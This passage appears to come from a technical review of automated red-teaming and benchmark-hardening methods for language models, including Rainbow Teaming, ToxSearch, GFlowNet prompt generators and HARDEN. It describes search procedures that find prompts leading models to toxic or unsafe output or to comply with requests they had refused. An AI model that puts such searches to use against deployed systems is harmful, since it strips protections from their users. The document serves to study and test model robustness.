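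4. Old candidates and approved rewordings compete together, as in (μ + λ) selection, and the best go on.

The search stops when the probability passes a threshold or the rounds run out. Scoring the rewordings before checking them saves money, because the stronger model checks only those that would improve the result.

Liang and colleagues tested 347 questions on which every target model had favoured the right answer. They counted a question as a success if at least one of 30 runs produced a wrong option with a false or unfaithful explanation. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the success rate rose from 10% with the original wording to 37% with the new wording. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 64% to 81%. The measure is lenient, since 30 attempts at the original wording were enough to produce such an error from Llama-3-8B on most questions.

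The reported rate of changed meanings is zero, but the model that measured it had also approved the rewordings. When two people judged a sample, one agreed with 77% of the model's approvals and the other with 68%. If that sample is typical, a sizeable minority of the successful rewordings slightly changed the question.

The newest target models in that study date from early 2025. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) adapted the method to somewhat newer models and to questions that a model must answer from a supplied document. Commercial services often hide the probabilities, so a judge model scored each response on five yes-or-no criteria, and the sum served as fitness. The hardest documents contained deliberately false statements that the model was supposed to follow. On these, the search made 47%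 to 70% of previously faithful responses unfaithful, depending on which of five commercial models it targeted. On a set with shorter documents and easier questions, the range was 10% to 40%. The targets included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but no larger reasoning models, to which the result may not extend.

### HARDEN, step by step

Both of those searches change only the question. In *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), the search can also change the supporting document, while the expected answer stays fixed. *HARDEN* uses three professional test sets: FinQA, which asks for calculations from company reports; PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about medical research; and ContractNLI, which asks whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a statement.

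Before the search begins, an agent (a language model that uses tools) studies a sample of cases and lists eight to eleven *complexity axes*, which are ways to make realistic material harder to use. The ten for FinQA include shortening row labels to the abbreviations that companies use, adding plausible neighbouring rows, mixing number formats, moving a fact into a footnote and scattering conversion errors over irrelevant passages. Another agent, which is not allowed to see the test set, finds comparable data and real company filings on the web and writes a scoring guide for realism.

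The search then looks for the input *x*′ with the lowest score

*s*(*x*′) = (1/*T*) × the sum of the grades of *T* responses to *x*′.

When the grades are 0 or 1, this is the pass rate. The new input must also meet four conditions:

- *Correctness*: the evidence needed to reach the expected answer is still there.
- *Realism*: the input could plausibly occur in the field.
- *Artifact validity*: the files are well formed, and the original test set's code can run them.
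- *A score above zero*: at least one of the *T* responses gets some credit.

Claude Opus 4.8 writes the variants. The same model then judges each variant in separate calls, three for correctness and three for realism, and a variant passes each check with at least two of the three votes. Ordinary code tests artifact validity. Using the same model to write and judge the variants is a weakness, because a misreading that leads it to write a faulty variant may also lead it to approve that variant.

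The zero rule guards against variants that have broken the task, but only roughly. With ten responses, a valid variant with a true pass rate of 0.1 has a 35% chance of scoring zero, so the rule discards some of the hardest valid variants. It also keeps many broken variants when there are few possible answers. On a PubMedQA question that has become unanswerable, a model guessing among three labels has about a 98% chance of matching the expected label at least once in ten tries. A chance match is much less likely on FinQA, where the answer is usually a specific number.

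If two variants have the same score, the search prefers the one with the higher *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely the responses scatter after the program groups those that mean the same thing. Suppose two FinQA variants both score 0.5, but the five wrong responses all give the same number for the first variant and five different numbers for the second. The entropies are about 0.30 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the search keeps the second. This choice is debatable, because five identical wrong numbers suggest a specific misreading that a developer could investigate, while scattered ones may only show that the model was guessing.

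Kumaran and colleagues ran four generations with 11 variants each, kept the best five prompts and took ten responses per variant. Each variant follows one complexity axis. The program favours axes that have already produced valid, harder variants, but varies the axes within a generation. Only the best of the five surviving prompts becomes the next parent, so the other four seem to have no effect, and the search behaves like (1 + 11) selection. If no variant beats the original case by the end, the program keeps the original.

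In one ContractNLI case, the question was whether a confidentiality agreement requires the parties to return or destroy information when the agreement ends. The agreement doesn't mention this. The search added a ceremonial preamble and some postal addresses but didn't change the operative clauses, and the largest target model's score fell from 1.0 to 0.3.

The target models were three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model family, and 200 cases were drawn from each test set. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 also rewrote each case once after seeing five difficult examples, with and without web access. The table gives the average change in accuracy, apparently in percentage points.

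| Test set | HARDEN | One rewrite | One rewrite with web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FinQA | −16.1 | −1.4 | −2.4 |
| PubMedQA | −36.3 | +3.9 | +5.6 |
| ContractNLI | −15.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

HARDEN lowered the target's accuracy on 52.4% of cases, compared with 12.7% and 13.3% for the single rewrites. Average accuracy fell by about as much for the largest model (21.2) as for the smallest (21.5), which Kumaran and colleagues take as a sign that the method keeps working as models improve. But the search hardened a smaller share of cases for the largest model, about 41%, than it did overall.

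### Was it the search or the number of tries?

The comparison gave the single-rewrite methods one attempt per case and HARDEN up to 44, with up to 440 target responses to choose from. Kumaran and colleagues say that their method costs much more, but the comparison can't show whether the gain came from building on earlier variants or just from making more attempts.

A fairer control would generate 44 independent rewrites of the original case, apply the same checks and keep the one with the lowest score. If each rewrite independently had a 13% chance of making the case harder, five rewrites would be enough to harden about half the cases (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). That estimate is surely too optimistic, because some cases probably can't be made harder by any rewrite, but the control would have 44 attempts, far more than five.

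Some of the 13% is presumably noise. Single rewrites raised average accuracy about as often as they lowered it, and a case counts as hardened whenever ten responses to the new version happen to score worse than ten to the old. A search that keeps the lowest of many such scores also selects partly for noise. The 36-point drop on PubMedQA is too large to dismiss as noise, but the evidence doesn't yet show that evolution beats repeated sampling.

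### The human study of HARDEN's checks

The results also depend on whether the hardened cases are still correct and realistic. Kumaran and colleagues tested the realism check by having people judge the same cases it did: 20 originals from each test set, 20 generated by GPT-5.6 Sol and 20 generated by the much older GPT-3.5.

On FinQA, the check accepted 90% of the originals, 95% of the GPT-5.6 Sol cases and none of the GPT-3.5 cases. People accepted 60%, 70% and 60%, respectively. The check and the people agreed on 51.7% of cases, close to the 53% or so expected by chance at these acceptance rates. The people may be the weaker judges, since they accepted the GPT-3.5 cases as often as the originals. The check flagged 19 of the 20 GPT-3.5 cases for a missing or badly deficient financial table. On PubMedQA, the check and the people agreed on 85% of cases, but the check itself accepted 90% of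 the GPT-3.5 cases.

The correctness study is harder to interpret. It covered 40 variants from FinQA and PubMedQA, 20 that the check had approved and 20 that it had rejected. Most participants accepted 39 of the 40, including 19 of the rejected ones. Either the check rejects many sound variants, or the participants did not notice the missing evidence. Kumaran and colleagues screened the participants by job role but did not verify their expertise.

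A follow-up tested the check on 21 FinQA pairs whose correct labels the researchers had agreed among themselves, and it matched 18 of those labels. This result is more convincing, but the researchers had made the faulty pairs by altering critical evidence. Such faults are probably easier to detect than the errors that arise in a search, especially since selection favours errors that the check misses.

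Kumaran and colleagues also tested only one family of target models, and not whether cases hardened against one model are hard for another. They switched off the models' reasoning after a preliminary trial found no consistent benefit from it. One model lost 3.3 points on FinQA and another gained 3.3 on PubMedQA, but each figure comes from 15 cases with two responses each, so 3.3 points is a single response. The trial also used only original cases, so it can't show whether reasoning would keep a model from being misled by the boilerplate added to the confidentiality agreement.

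### Which edits work best

*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) compared ten kinds of mutation and two kinds of crossover in a search for prompts that lead a small Llama model to write toxic text. A prompt's fitness was the toxicity of the model's response, which an automatic service scored from 0 to 1. The search began with 100 questions, ran for 50 generations, and was repeated ten times.

In early versions of their search, Shelar and Desell fixed the population size, but the prompts soon converged on a single topic and produced no toxic responses. Shelar and Desell therefore let the population grow and removed only prompts that scored below 3% of the current best. Prompts within 30% of the best formed a top tier. The search normally drew parents from both the top tier and the rest, but drew more from the rest if the best score had not improved for five generations. Other searches keep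 prompts varied by using an archive or separate species of prompts.

For all twelve operators, children scored lower than their parents on average, by 0.06 to 0.18. The search progressed only because selection kept the children that scored higher. The table compares six of the operators.

| Operator | Unusable output | Output reaching the top tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace words with opposites | 4.8% | 6.3% |
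| Replace words with synonyms | 12.6% | 5.9% |
| Mask a word and fill the gap | 28.0% | 5.6% |
| Write a new prompt after seeing the ten best | 44.0% | 8.3% |
| Add typing errors | 53.6% | 3.0% |
| Pair similar sentences from two parents | 0.0% | 2.0% |

Shelar and Desell conclude that small word-level edits give the best results for a fixed budget. These edits are the most consistent, because little of their output is unusable. But writing a new prompt based on the ten best produced more top-tier prompts per attempt, even though 44% of its output was unusable. Only one of the 66 pairs of operators differed significantly in this rate after correction for multiple comparisons, so the data give little support for a ranking. Some output was unusable because the generator, another copy of the Llama model, refused to write the variant. A few lines of code could add typing errors instead, which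 would avoid refusals for that kind of edit.

Sharma and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. When rewordings had to preserve the original meaning, searches that swapped single words succeeded on at most 27% of previously faithful responses from open models, while the version of SECA for open models succeeded on 15% to 61%. The results probably differ because the toxicity search didn't have to preserve meaning. Replacing a word with its opposite changes the request, but that doesn't matter if the grader scores only the response's toxicity. In the baker question, changing "sells" to "buys" would change the answer from 29 to 67.

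### Mutation without feedback

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) removes the target model from the loop. It aims to test claims in system cards, the documents in which developers describe how a model behaves. Many of these claims are about refusing harmful requests, so the paper starts from 97 requests that a model should refuse.

Their program repeatedly picked a prompt and one of seven edits at random, then applied the edit to the prompt. It could replace words with near-synonyms, insert or delete an adjective or adverb, change the first person to the third or the reverse, paraphrase the whole request, or substitute one identity group for another. Four automatic checks rejected prompts that were ungrammatical, unnatural, too different in meaning (except for identity substitutions) or nearly identical to another prompt. Prompts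 that passed went back into the pool, so edits could accumulate. The researchers then selected 1,836 edited prompts for variety and closeness to the original meaning.

Model responses played no part in selecting these prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 therefore received the same prompts, not ones fitted to either model's weaknesses, and the failure rate reflects this set of edits rather than how well a search found failures. This approach is less efficient than such a search because most of the prompts don't reveal a failure.

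Models were given edited versions of requests they had refused, in about 3,400 pairings of a model with an edited prompt. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 of these as cases where the model complied. Three researchers reviewed all 312 and confirmed 19. In most of the others, the edit had changed the intent of the request or the model hadn't really complied. Edits kept the original intent in 89% of a general sample of 150 edited prompts, but in only 28% of the flagged cases.

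Moshood and colleagues decline to rank the seven edits on the basis of 19 cases. Identity substitution had the most automatic flags, 100 compared with 95 for paraphrasing, but review confirmed only 3 of its cases and 8 for paraphrasing. The operator figures from the toxicity search are based on one automatic score per prompt.

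## Searching for varied failures

A search that selects prompts by a single score tends to return many versions of one failure. Suppose it keeps the five prompts that the target model fails most often. One prompt has a failure rate of 0.5, and most rewordings of it score about as high. Another prompt reveals a different error and has a failure rate of 0.3. Once the search finds four rewordings of the first prompt that score above 0.3, they and the original fill all five places, and the results no longer include the second error. Early versions of ToxSearch settled on a single topic in this way, and the reward-trained generator of Perez and colleagues kept repeating one pattern.

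### MAP-Elites

Raising the mutation rate or selecting for variety can delay a search's convergence on one or a few solutions, but Mouret and Clune (2015) note in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that it still tends to happen early. In their algorithm, MAP-Elites, each candidate competes only with others of its kind. In robot design, for example, the algorithm looks for the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight.

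Applied to prompts, it works like this:

1. Choose one or more *descriptors*, which are features in which the prompts should differ, such as topic and length.
2. Divide each descriptor into categories or ranges. Every combination is a *cell*, and each cell can hold one prompt.
3. Put some starting prompts into the cells where they belong.
4. Pick a stored prompt at random, mutate a copy of it, and work out the copy's descriptors and fitness.
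5. If the copy's cell is empty, store it there. If the cell has an occupant, replace the occupant only if the copy scores higher. Return to step 4.

Let *d*(*x*) be the cell of prompt *x* and *f*(*x*) its fitness. For every cell *z*, the algorithm looks for the prompt with the highest *f*(*x*) among those with *d*(*x*) = *z*. The stored prompts form the *archive*, and researchers call this kind of search *quality-diversity search*.

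Some cells may still be empty when the search ends. Mouret and Clune explain that either nothing fits the cell or the search failed to find something that does. An empty cell is therefore not evidence that the target model is reliable on that kind of prompt.

### Filling a grid by hand

The grid below has three topics (shops, dates and roads) and three lengths (up to 12 words, 13 to 20, and more than 20). Fitness is now the failure rate, so higher is better. The rates are again invented.

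| Step | Prompt | Made from | Failure rate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 19 rolls. How many rolls are left? (29) | Seed | 0.0 | Enters shops, medium |
| 2 | What day is it 10 days after a Monday? (Thursday) | Seed | 0.1 | Enters dates, short |
| 3 | A baker fills half a dozen trays with 8 rolls each and sells 19 rolls. How many rolls are left? (29) | 1 | 0.1 | Replaces 1 |
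| 4 | A festival starts on a Monday and lasts 10 days, counting the Monday. On which day of the week does it end? (Wednesday) | 2 | 0.5 | Enters dates, long |
| 5 | A 90-metre road has a lamp every 10 metres, including both ends. How many lamps are there? (10) | 4 | 0.4 | Enters roads, medium |
| 6 | A 60-metre road has a tree every 5 metres, including both ends. How many trees are there? (13) | 5 | 0.3 | Loses to 5 |
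| 7 | A baker fills half a dozen blue trays with 8 rolls each and sells 19 rolls. How many rolls are left? (29) | 3 | 0.1 | Enters shops, long |
| 8 | Rolls cost €2 for 3. How much do 12 rolls cost? (€8) | 3 | 0.0 | Enters shops, short |

After eight steps, the archive looks like this:

| | Up to 12 words | 13 to 20 words | More than 20 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Shops** | Price of 12 rolls, 0.0 | Half a dozen trays, 0.1 | Half a dozen blue trays, 0.1 |
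| **Dates** | Ten days after a Monday, 0.1 | empty | Ten-day festival, 0.5 |
| **Roads** | empty | Lamps, 0.4 | empty |

Six of the nine cells are full, so *coverage* is 67%, and the average failure rate in the full cells is 0.2. A search that kept only the three prompts with the highest failure rates, out of the same eight, would have chosen the festival, the lamps and the trees. The archive rejected the trees and kept the half-dozen question, which a model might fail for a different reason.

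Two entries show that a prompt can fill a cell without revealing a new kind of failure. The model never failed the question about the price of rolls, which is in the archive only because no other prompt was both short and about shops. The prompt about blue trays is nearly a copy of another stored prompt, but an extra adjective makes it 21 words long instead of 20, which puts it in a different cell.

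### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, adapted MAP-Elites to prompts for language models. They changed it in three ways.

The program picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a cell for the new prompt before creating it, favouring cells where the search has had little success. A language model then rewrites the stored prompt to fit that cell, making one edit for each descriptor. This spreads the search over the whole grid, and nobody has to build a classifier to sort prompts into cells. However, a rewrite that stays mostly on its old topic still goes into the new topic's cell.

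Next, a filter discards any rewrite that is too similar to its parent in wording. In one test it removed about 24% of them.

The last change is to step 5, where a judge model compares the target's response to the new prompt with its response to the occupant and decides which prompt worked better. The judge votes several times with the order swapped, because judge models can favour whichever response they see first. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparisons to scores partly because a score has a maximum. Once an occupant scores 1.0, no new prompt can beat it, even one that produces a much clearer failure.

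In the question-answering experiment, the search looked for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B, a small open model, would get wrong. The descriptors were topic, question word (such as "who" or "when") and length. To vary length, the rewriting model was simply prompted to lengthen or shorten the question. With no answer key, the judge compared the target's answer with one from the 70-billion-parameter version of the same model and based a question's fitness on whether the answers were correct. This check can miss mistakes that both models make, and models from the same family probably share many.

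For the baseline, the program wrote every question from scratch and did not mutate stored ones.

| | Rainbow Teaming | From scratch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average fitness | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Coverage | 97% | 90% |
| Self-BLEU (overlap in wording between questions; lower is more varied) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Most of the cells that the baseline left empty were for short questions. Reusing stored questions seems to help, presumably because it is easier to shorten a question that already works, or change its topic, than to invent one. In the hand-filled grid, the lamps question came from the festival question in the same way. But the baseline also filled an archive, so the comparison doesn't show that a grid finds more kinds of failure than a search on a single score.

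In the safety experiments, most prompts in nearly all the final archives led the target models of the time to give unsafe responses. In ablations on the same task, the search did worse when mutations had to stay within their parent's cell, which again suggests that prompts in one cell help the search find good prompts for others. Removing the similarity filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search copied a few very effective prompts into many cells. The grid alone therefore did not keep the prompts varied. The filter doesn't guarantee variety either, because it compares a prompt only with its parent, so two children of one parent can be near-copies of each other.

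The target models are obsolete. The 2026 studies below use newer small models, but they all concern safety, so they don't test whether the question-answering result still holds.

### Species instead of cells

A fixed grid can only show variety in features chosen beforehand, a limitation that Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge. *Speciation* lets groups of prompts form during the search. The program sorts prompts into species by measured similarity and chooses parents so that several species continue to develop.

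Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, added speciation to ToxSearch, grouping similar prompts into species. A new prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the species' leader, which is its highest-scoring member. Otherwise it goes into a reserve pool, where a new species can form. In measuring the distance between two prompts, differences in their *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) count for 70%, and differences in eight automatic ratings of the model's responses count for 30%. A species that has stopped improving no longer supplies parents for new prompts.

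Over five runs, the version with species had a peak toxicity score of 0.73, compared with 0.47 for ordinary ToxSearch, though the paper also gives the maximum as 1.0 in one place. It also covered more topics. The median score of the top ten prompts was 0.66, compared with 0.45. The 95th percentile was almost the same, at 0.30 and 0.31, so speciation improved the few most toxic prompts and hardly changed the rest. Shelar and Desell did not compare it with a MAP-Elites grid, so it's unclear whether species work better than grid cells.

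Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, then varied the definition of a species. They compared two measures of similarity, one based on embeddings and the other on a model that judges whether each prompt implies the other. They combined each measure with two grouping rules. The leader rule requires a prompt to be close to the species' leader, while the chain rule only requires it to be close to some well-connected member. For example, if the baker question resembles a question about a bakery's ten-day sale, which in turn resembles the festival question, the chain rule could put all three in one species even though the baker and festival questions have little in common.

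They first sorted 3,139 stored prompts with each combination, then ran ten new searches per combination, each with 2,000 evaluations. The last column gives the median, across runs, of the 50 best prompts' average score.

| Similarity | Grouping rule | Species among stored prompts | Members off their species' topic | Score in new searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings | Leader | 356 | 0.14% | 0.69 |
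| Embeddings | Chain | 167 | 1.7% | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 463 | 6.6% | 0.63 |
| Implication | Chain | 10 | 80.6% | 0.80 |
| No species | | | | 0.60 |

The same prompts can form 463 species or 10, depending on the definition of a species. When the definition used implication and chains, one species contained 96% of the prompts that belonged to any species. That combination still tied for the best score, and its new searches typically ended with two species.

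The chain rule scored higher than the leader rule, but not reliably. The 95% interval for its advantage ran from −0.11 to 0.22 with embeddings and from just below zero to 0.32 with implication. In all the searches, the best prompts became more alike as scores rose, and neither rule consistently slowed this.

Shelar and Desell found the clearest difference when they looked at topics. Among results scoring above 0.9, the combination of embeddings and chains had 21 species on 20 topics. Implication and chains had 70 ungrouped prompts on only seven topics, and 34 of the prompts shared the topic of a single starting prompt. The score and the number of species would not have shown this narrow coverage. They recommend reporting fitness, population structure, variety of meaning and topic coverage together, which seems right.

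### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another approach is to train the generator, but without the repetition that ordinary reward training tends to cause. A *GFlowNet* (generative flow network) has a different training goal: the generator should produce each prompt *y* with probability

π(*y*) = *R*(*y*) / *Z*,

where *R*(*y*) is the prompt's reward and *Z* is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. If the only prompts were the festival, the lamps and the half-dozen trays, and their failure rates were the rewards, *Z* would be 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1. The generator should then produce them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. A generator trained only to maximise reward would do best by always asking about the festival.

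In practice nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts. Earlier versions estimated *Z* during training, which made training unstable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, remove *Z* by comparing prompts in pairs. The ratio of two prompts' probabilities should equal the ratio of their rewards, so training reduces

(log [π(*y*₁) / π(*y*₂)] − log [*R*(*y*₁) / *R*(*y*₂)])².

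The generator should produce the festival prompt five times as often as the one about the half-dozen trays. If it produces it 20 times as often, the loss is (log 20 − log 5)² ≈ 1.92, and the loss falls to zero as the ratio approaches five. Training skips pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference may be noise. It also gives no reward to a prompt whose least likely words look like gibberish, because automatic toxicity classifiers sometimes give gibberish a moderate score.

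Kwon and colleagues drew 1,024 prompts from each method and tested them on a small Qwen2.5 model. To measure diversity, they grouped the successful prompts by embedding similarity and counted the clusters.

| Method | Success rate | Clusters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward training | 91.7% | 3 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

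The gain in variety over the earlier GFlowNet is large, with almost no loss in success rate. Much of it seems to come from the rule against gibberish. In the ablations, the earlier GFlowNet found 14 clusters with the usual safeguard, which keeps the generator close to its original wording, and 67 with the new rule. Pairwise comparison raised this to 108, and skipping near-equal pairs to 121. But replacing *Z* with a simple batch average gave 106, so pairwise comparison adds little until the method also filters out noise by skipping near-equal pairs.

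The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is harder to assess because its 66.1% success rate conflicts with another table, which lists 38 successes among 1,024 prompts, or 3.7%. The lower figure is more plausible because Kwon and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming's success rate as low. In that table, Rainbow Teaming's 38 successes form 33 clusters, while Stable-GFlowNet's 976 form 107. Nearly all of Rainbow Teaming's successes were different from one another, and Stable-GFlowNet found more clusters partly because it had 25 times as many successes to group.

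Rainbow Teaming did better on other measures. The average distance between its prompts was 0.79, compared with 0.48 for Stable-GFlowNet, and its self-BLEU was 0.29, compared with 0.64. On these results, an evaluator who wants as many different successes as possible from a fixed number of prompts would choose Stable-GFlowNet, but Rainbow Teaming may be better for one who wants a small set of prompts that differ as much as possible.

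### Two cells, one error

Even the ranking by number of clusters depends on the clustering method. The table shows how many clusters three clustering methods found in the same successful prompts. HDBSCAN finds dense groups and leaves out isolated prompts, while the Louvain method finds communities in a network of similar prompts. Jailbreak-R1 is another trained generator.

| Source of prompts | Greedy clustering | HDBSCAN | Louvain |
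| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 107 | 81 | 88 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 78 | 8 | 78 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 5 | 33 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 15 | 18 | 15 |

Stable-GFlowNet ranks first each time, but the earlier GFlowNet moves from last to second under HDBSCAN. HDBSCAN doesn't count failures that the search found only once, though these may be the ones an evaluator is looking for.

All these measures also describe the prompts, but an evaluator who is mapping failure modes wants to know why the model failed. Suppose the model answers that the festival ends on a Thursday and that the road has 9 lamps. It has made the same mistake twice. It added ten days to Monday, although Monday is already the first day, and it counted the nine gaps between the lamps but not the lamp at the start.

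The second question still makes the set more varied by any of the measures. Adding the lamp question to the hand-filled grid raised the number of full cells from three to four. A question about street lighting shares few words with one about a festival, so an embedding model would probably place them far apart, and a clustering program would count two clusters. An evaluator could fill a much larger grid with the same error by adding questions about fences, page numbers and hotel nights.

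Training a generator to sample in proportion to reward doesn't solve this either. In the three-prompt example, 90% of the samples would contain the miscounting error. Every new setting for that error adds a prompt with its own reward, so the generator samples errors with many possible settings more often than errors with few.

Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, point out that the best solutions MAP-Elites finds in different cells tend to have much in common, so solutions can be well spread across the grid without being very different from each other. This helps the search, since a solution from one cell is a good starting point for another. But it also gives anyone counting causes of failure reason to expect duplicates, where prompts in different cells fail for the same reason.

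The measures can also rate two prompts as similar when they expose different errors. "A baker fills half a dozen trays" is nearly the same text as the original baker question. The model might answer 21 to the first because it reads "half a dozen" as five, and 48 to the second because it forgets the sale. A similarity filter might still discard one of the prompts as a copy.

The wrong answers are therefore more informative than the distance between the prompts, and follow-up questions can test the explanation they suggest. For the festival and the lamps, an evaluator could ask what day it is 9 days after a Monday and how many 10-metre gaps there are in 90 metres. If the model gets both right, it can do the arithmetic and is probably miscounting the ends. The evaluator could then add a hint such as "remember to count the first one" to both original questions. If the model then answers both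 correctly, the two cells probably contain the same failure mode.

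## Free-form questions with checkable answers

In the festival and lamps example, a person thought up the follow-up questions and worked out the answers. A language model can also write questions, given only a description such as "problems where both ends count", but it is harder to get a correct answer key. If the model has to answer its own questions unaided, the ones it gets right will tend to be easy for other strong models too, and its answers to harder ones will often be wrong.

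### Giving the generator an advantage

Evaluators get round this by giving the generator some help that the target doesn't get.

- *A source document.* The generator reads an article and asks about something in it. The target sees only the question.
- *Code.* The generator writes a question along with a program that computes the answer. For example, there are 19 ways to pack exactly 50 rolls into bags of 3, 4 and 7. A short loop finds this at once, but a model counting by hand can easily miss one.
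- *Working backwards.* The generator starts from the answer. It multiplies 83 by 97 to get 8,051, then asks which two whole numbers greater than 1 have that product. Finding the factors is harder than multiplying them.
- *An easier language.* The generator writes the question and answer in English, and a translation system puts both into a language that the target handles less well.

None of these methods guarantees a sound question. A document can support one answer without ruling out others, a program can compute the answer to a slightly different question, and a translation can change the meaning. Working backwards from an answer can produce a question with a second solution. The factors 83 and 97 are both prime, so no other pair fits, but a generator that started from 8 and 9 would get 72, which is also 6 × 12.

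### AutoBencher

In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) wrote down what they wanted from a test as a formula and had GPT-4 search for topics that scored well on it. A topic is a short description, such as "timeline of the Industrial Revolution". If *a*ₘ(*c*) is the accuracy of model *m* on questions about topic *c*, and *ā*(*c*) is the average over all models, then

difficulty(*c*) = 1 − the highest *a*ₘ(*c*),

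separability(*c*) = the average of |*a*ₘ(*c*) − *ā*(*c*)| over all models,

novelty(*c*) = 1 − the rank correlation between the models' actual and predicted accuracies.

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, and separability measures how far apart the models' scores are. For novelty, a regression predicts each model's accuracy on the new topic from its accuracy on existing tests. The rank correlation is 1 if the predicted order is right and −1 if it is exactly reversed. The search looks for the topic with the highest

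*J*(*c*) = novelty(*c*) + difficulty(*c*) + 10 × separability(*c*).

The factor of 10 brings separability up to the scale of the other two terms. The topic must also be *salient*, meaning important enough to test. For knowledge questions, this meant having a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views.

Suppose model A beats model B on all existing tests, and three salient topics give these invented accuracies:

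| Topic | A | B | Difficulty | Separability | Novelty | *J* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bread in ancient Rome | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Bread riots | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Bakers' guilds | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2 | 2.90 |

The guilds win because they reverse the expected order. (The example uses the order on existing tests as the prediction. A regression on only two models would fit them exactly, so novelty would always be zero.)

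Wrong answers in the key can also raise *J*. If a fifth of the answers in the key for ancient Rome were wrong, and neither model matched any of them, the models' accuracies would fall to 0.76 and 0.72, and *J* would rise from 0.30 to 0.44.

The search itself runs for eight rounds:

1. GPT-4 proposes five topics, and a filter removes any that aren't salient.
2. For each remaining topic, GPT-4 writes 50 questions and answers with the help of Wikipedia articles, Python code or a translation system.
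3. A target model answers the questions without that help.
4. The topics and the target's accuracy on each go into GPT-4's next prompt, which asks for topics where accuracy will be low.

GPT-4 receives entries like "Important events in WWII, 0.9" but not the individual questions that the target got wrong, so its input shows which topics are hard but not why. The program doesn't use novelty or separability until the end, when 17 models answer the questions and it computes *J* for every topic. GPT-4 then writes 300 to 500 questions on the topic with the best *J*. A run cost about $15, not counting the 17 models' answers.

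GPT-4 needed Wikipedia to write hard questions. When it wrote economics questions without Wikipedia, the best models answered all of them correctly, and the median model scored 95%.

Li and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to write questions on the topics the search found. The table compares both sets with existing human-written tests.

| Subject | Difficulty: existing tests | Difficulty: AutoBencher | Difficulty: crowdworkers | Novelty: existing tests | Novelty: AutoBencher | Novelty: crowdworkers |
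| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Economics | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Science | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

AutoBencher's maths questions were also harder and more novel than existing ones. The paper claims the same for every domain, but in its table the multilingual questions are much easier than the existing test (0.11 compared with 0.61).

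The crowdworkers' questions were much easier than GPT-4's on the same topics, so much of the difficulty came from GPT-4's particular questions. The paper's best-known findings are that Gemini Pro had gaps in its knowledge of Fordism and the Permian extinction. Gemini Pro usually ranked sixth in economics but fell to near the bottom on Fordism. It also came 15th of 17 on the crowdworkers' economics questions, which suggests that this gap is real. In science, it fell from seventh to 14th on GPT-4's questions about the extinction but came fifth on the crowdworkers' questions, so that gap may not exist.

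One of GPT-4's questions, about the fate of ammonoids (extinct relatives of squid) "during the Permian-Triassic extinction event", suggests what may have gone wrong. According to the answer key, they suffered a selective extinction 10 million years *before* the main event, so a model that answers the question as written doesn't match the key. Human checkers found about 5% of AutoBencher's answers wrong, and about 7% in history and science, but they judged answers against the source text, which is a weak test for questions with more than one reasonable answer.

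The target models are long out of date, but researchers still use these measures of difficulty and separability, including in the next study.

### Questions from textbook chapters

In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) generated 1,854 multiple-choice questions from 84 textbook chapters on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the answers.

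Gemini first summarised each chapter's definitions, procedures and theorems, and mapped how they depend on each other. It then built a *solution graph* before writing the question. Each point in the graph is an intermediate result, and each link is an operation taught in the chapter.

For a chapter on present value, the graph might start with an oven that will earn a baker €550 after one year and €605 after two, at an interest rate of 10%. The first payment is worth 550 / 1.1 = €500 today and the second 605 / 1.1² = €500, for a total of €1,000. The question is how much the oven's earnings are worth today. The wrong options, such as €1,155 (no discounting) and €1,050 (discounting both payments by one year), come from likely mistakes.

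Each draft then went through seven steps:

1. Gemini added anything a reader would need to solve the problem without the chapter.
2. Claude checked that each step of the solution was valid, that it led to the keyed answer and that the other options were wrong. It corrected any faults.
3. Gemini cut unnecessary words.
4. Gemini removed references to the book.
5. Gemini fixed contradictions and unclear wording.
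6. Claude made a final check of the format, the options and the kind of reasoning required.
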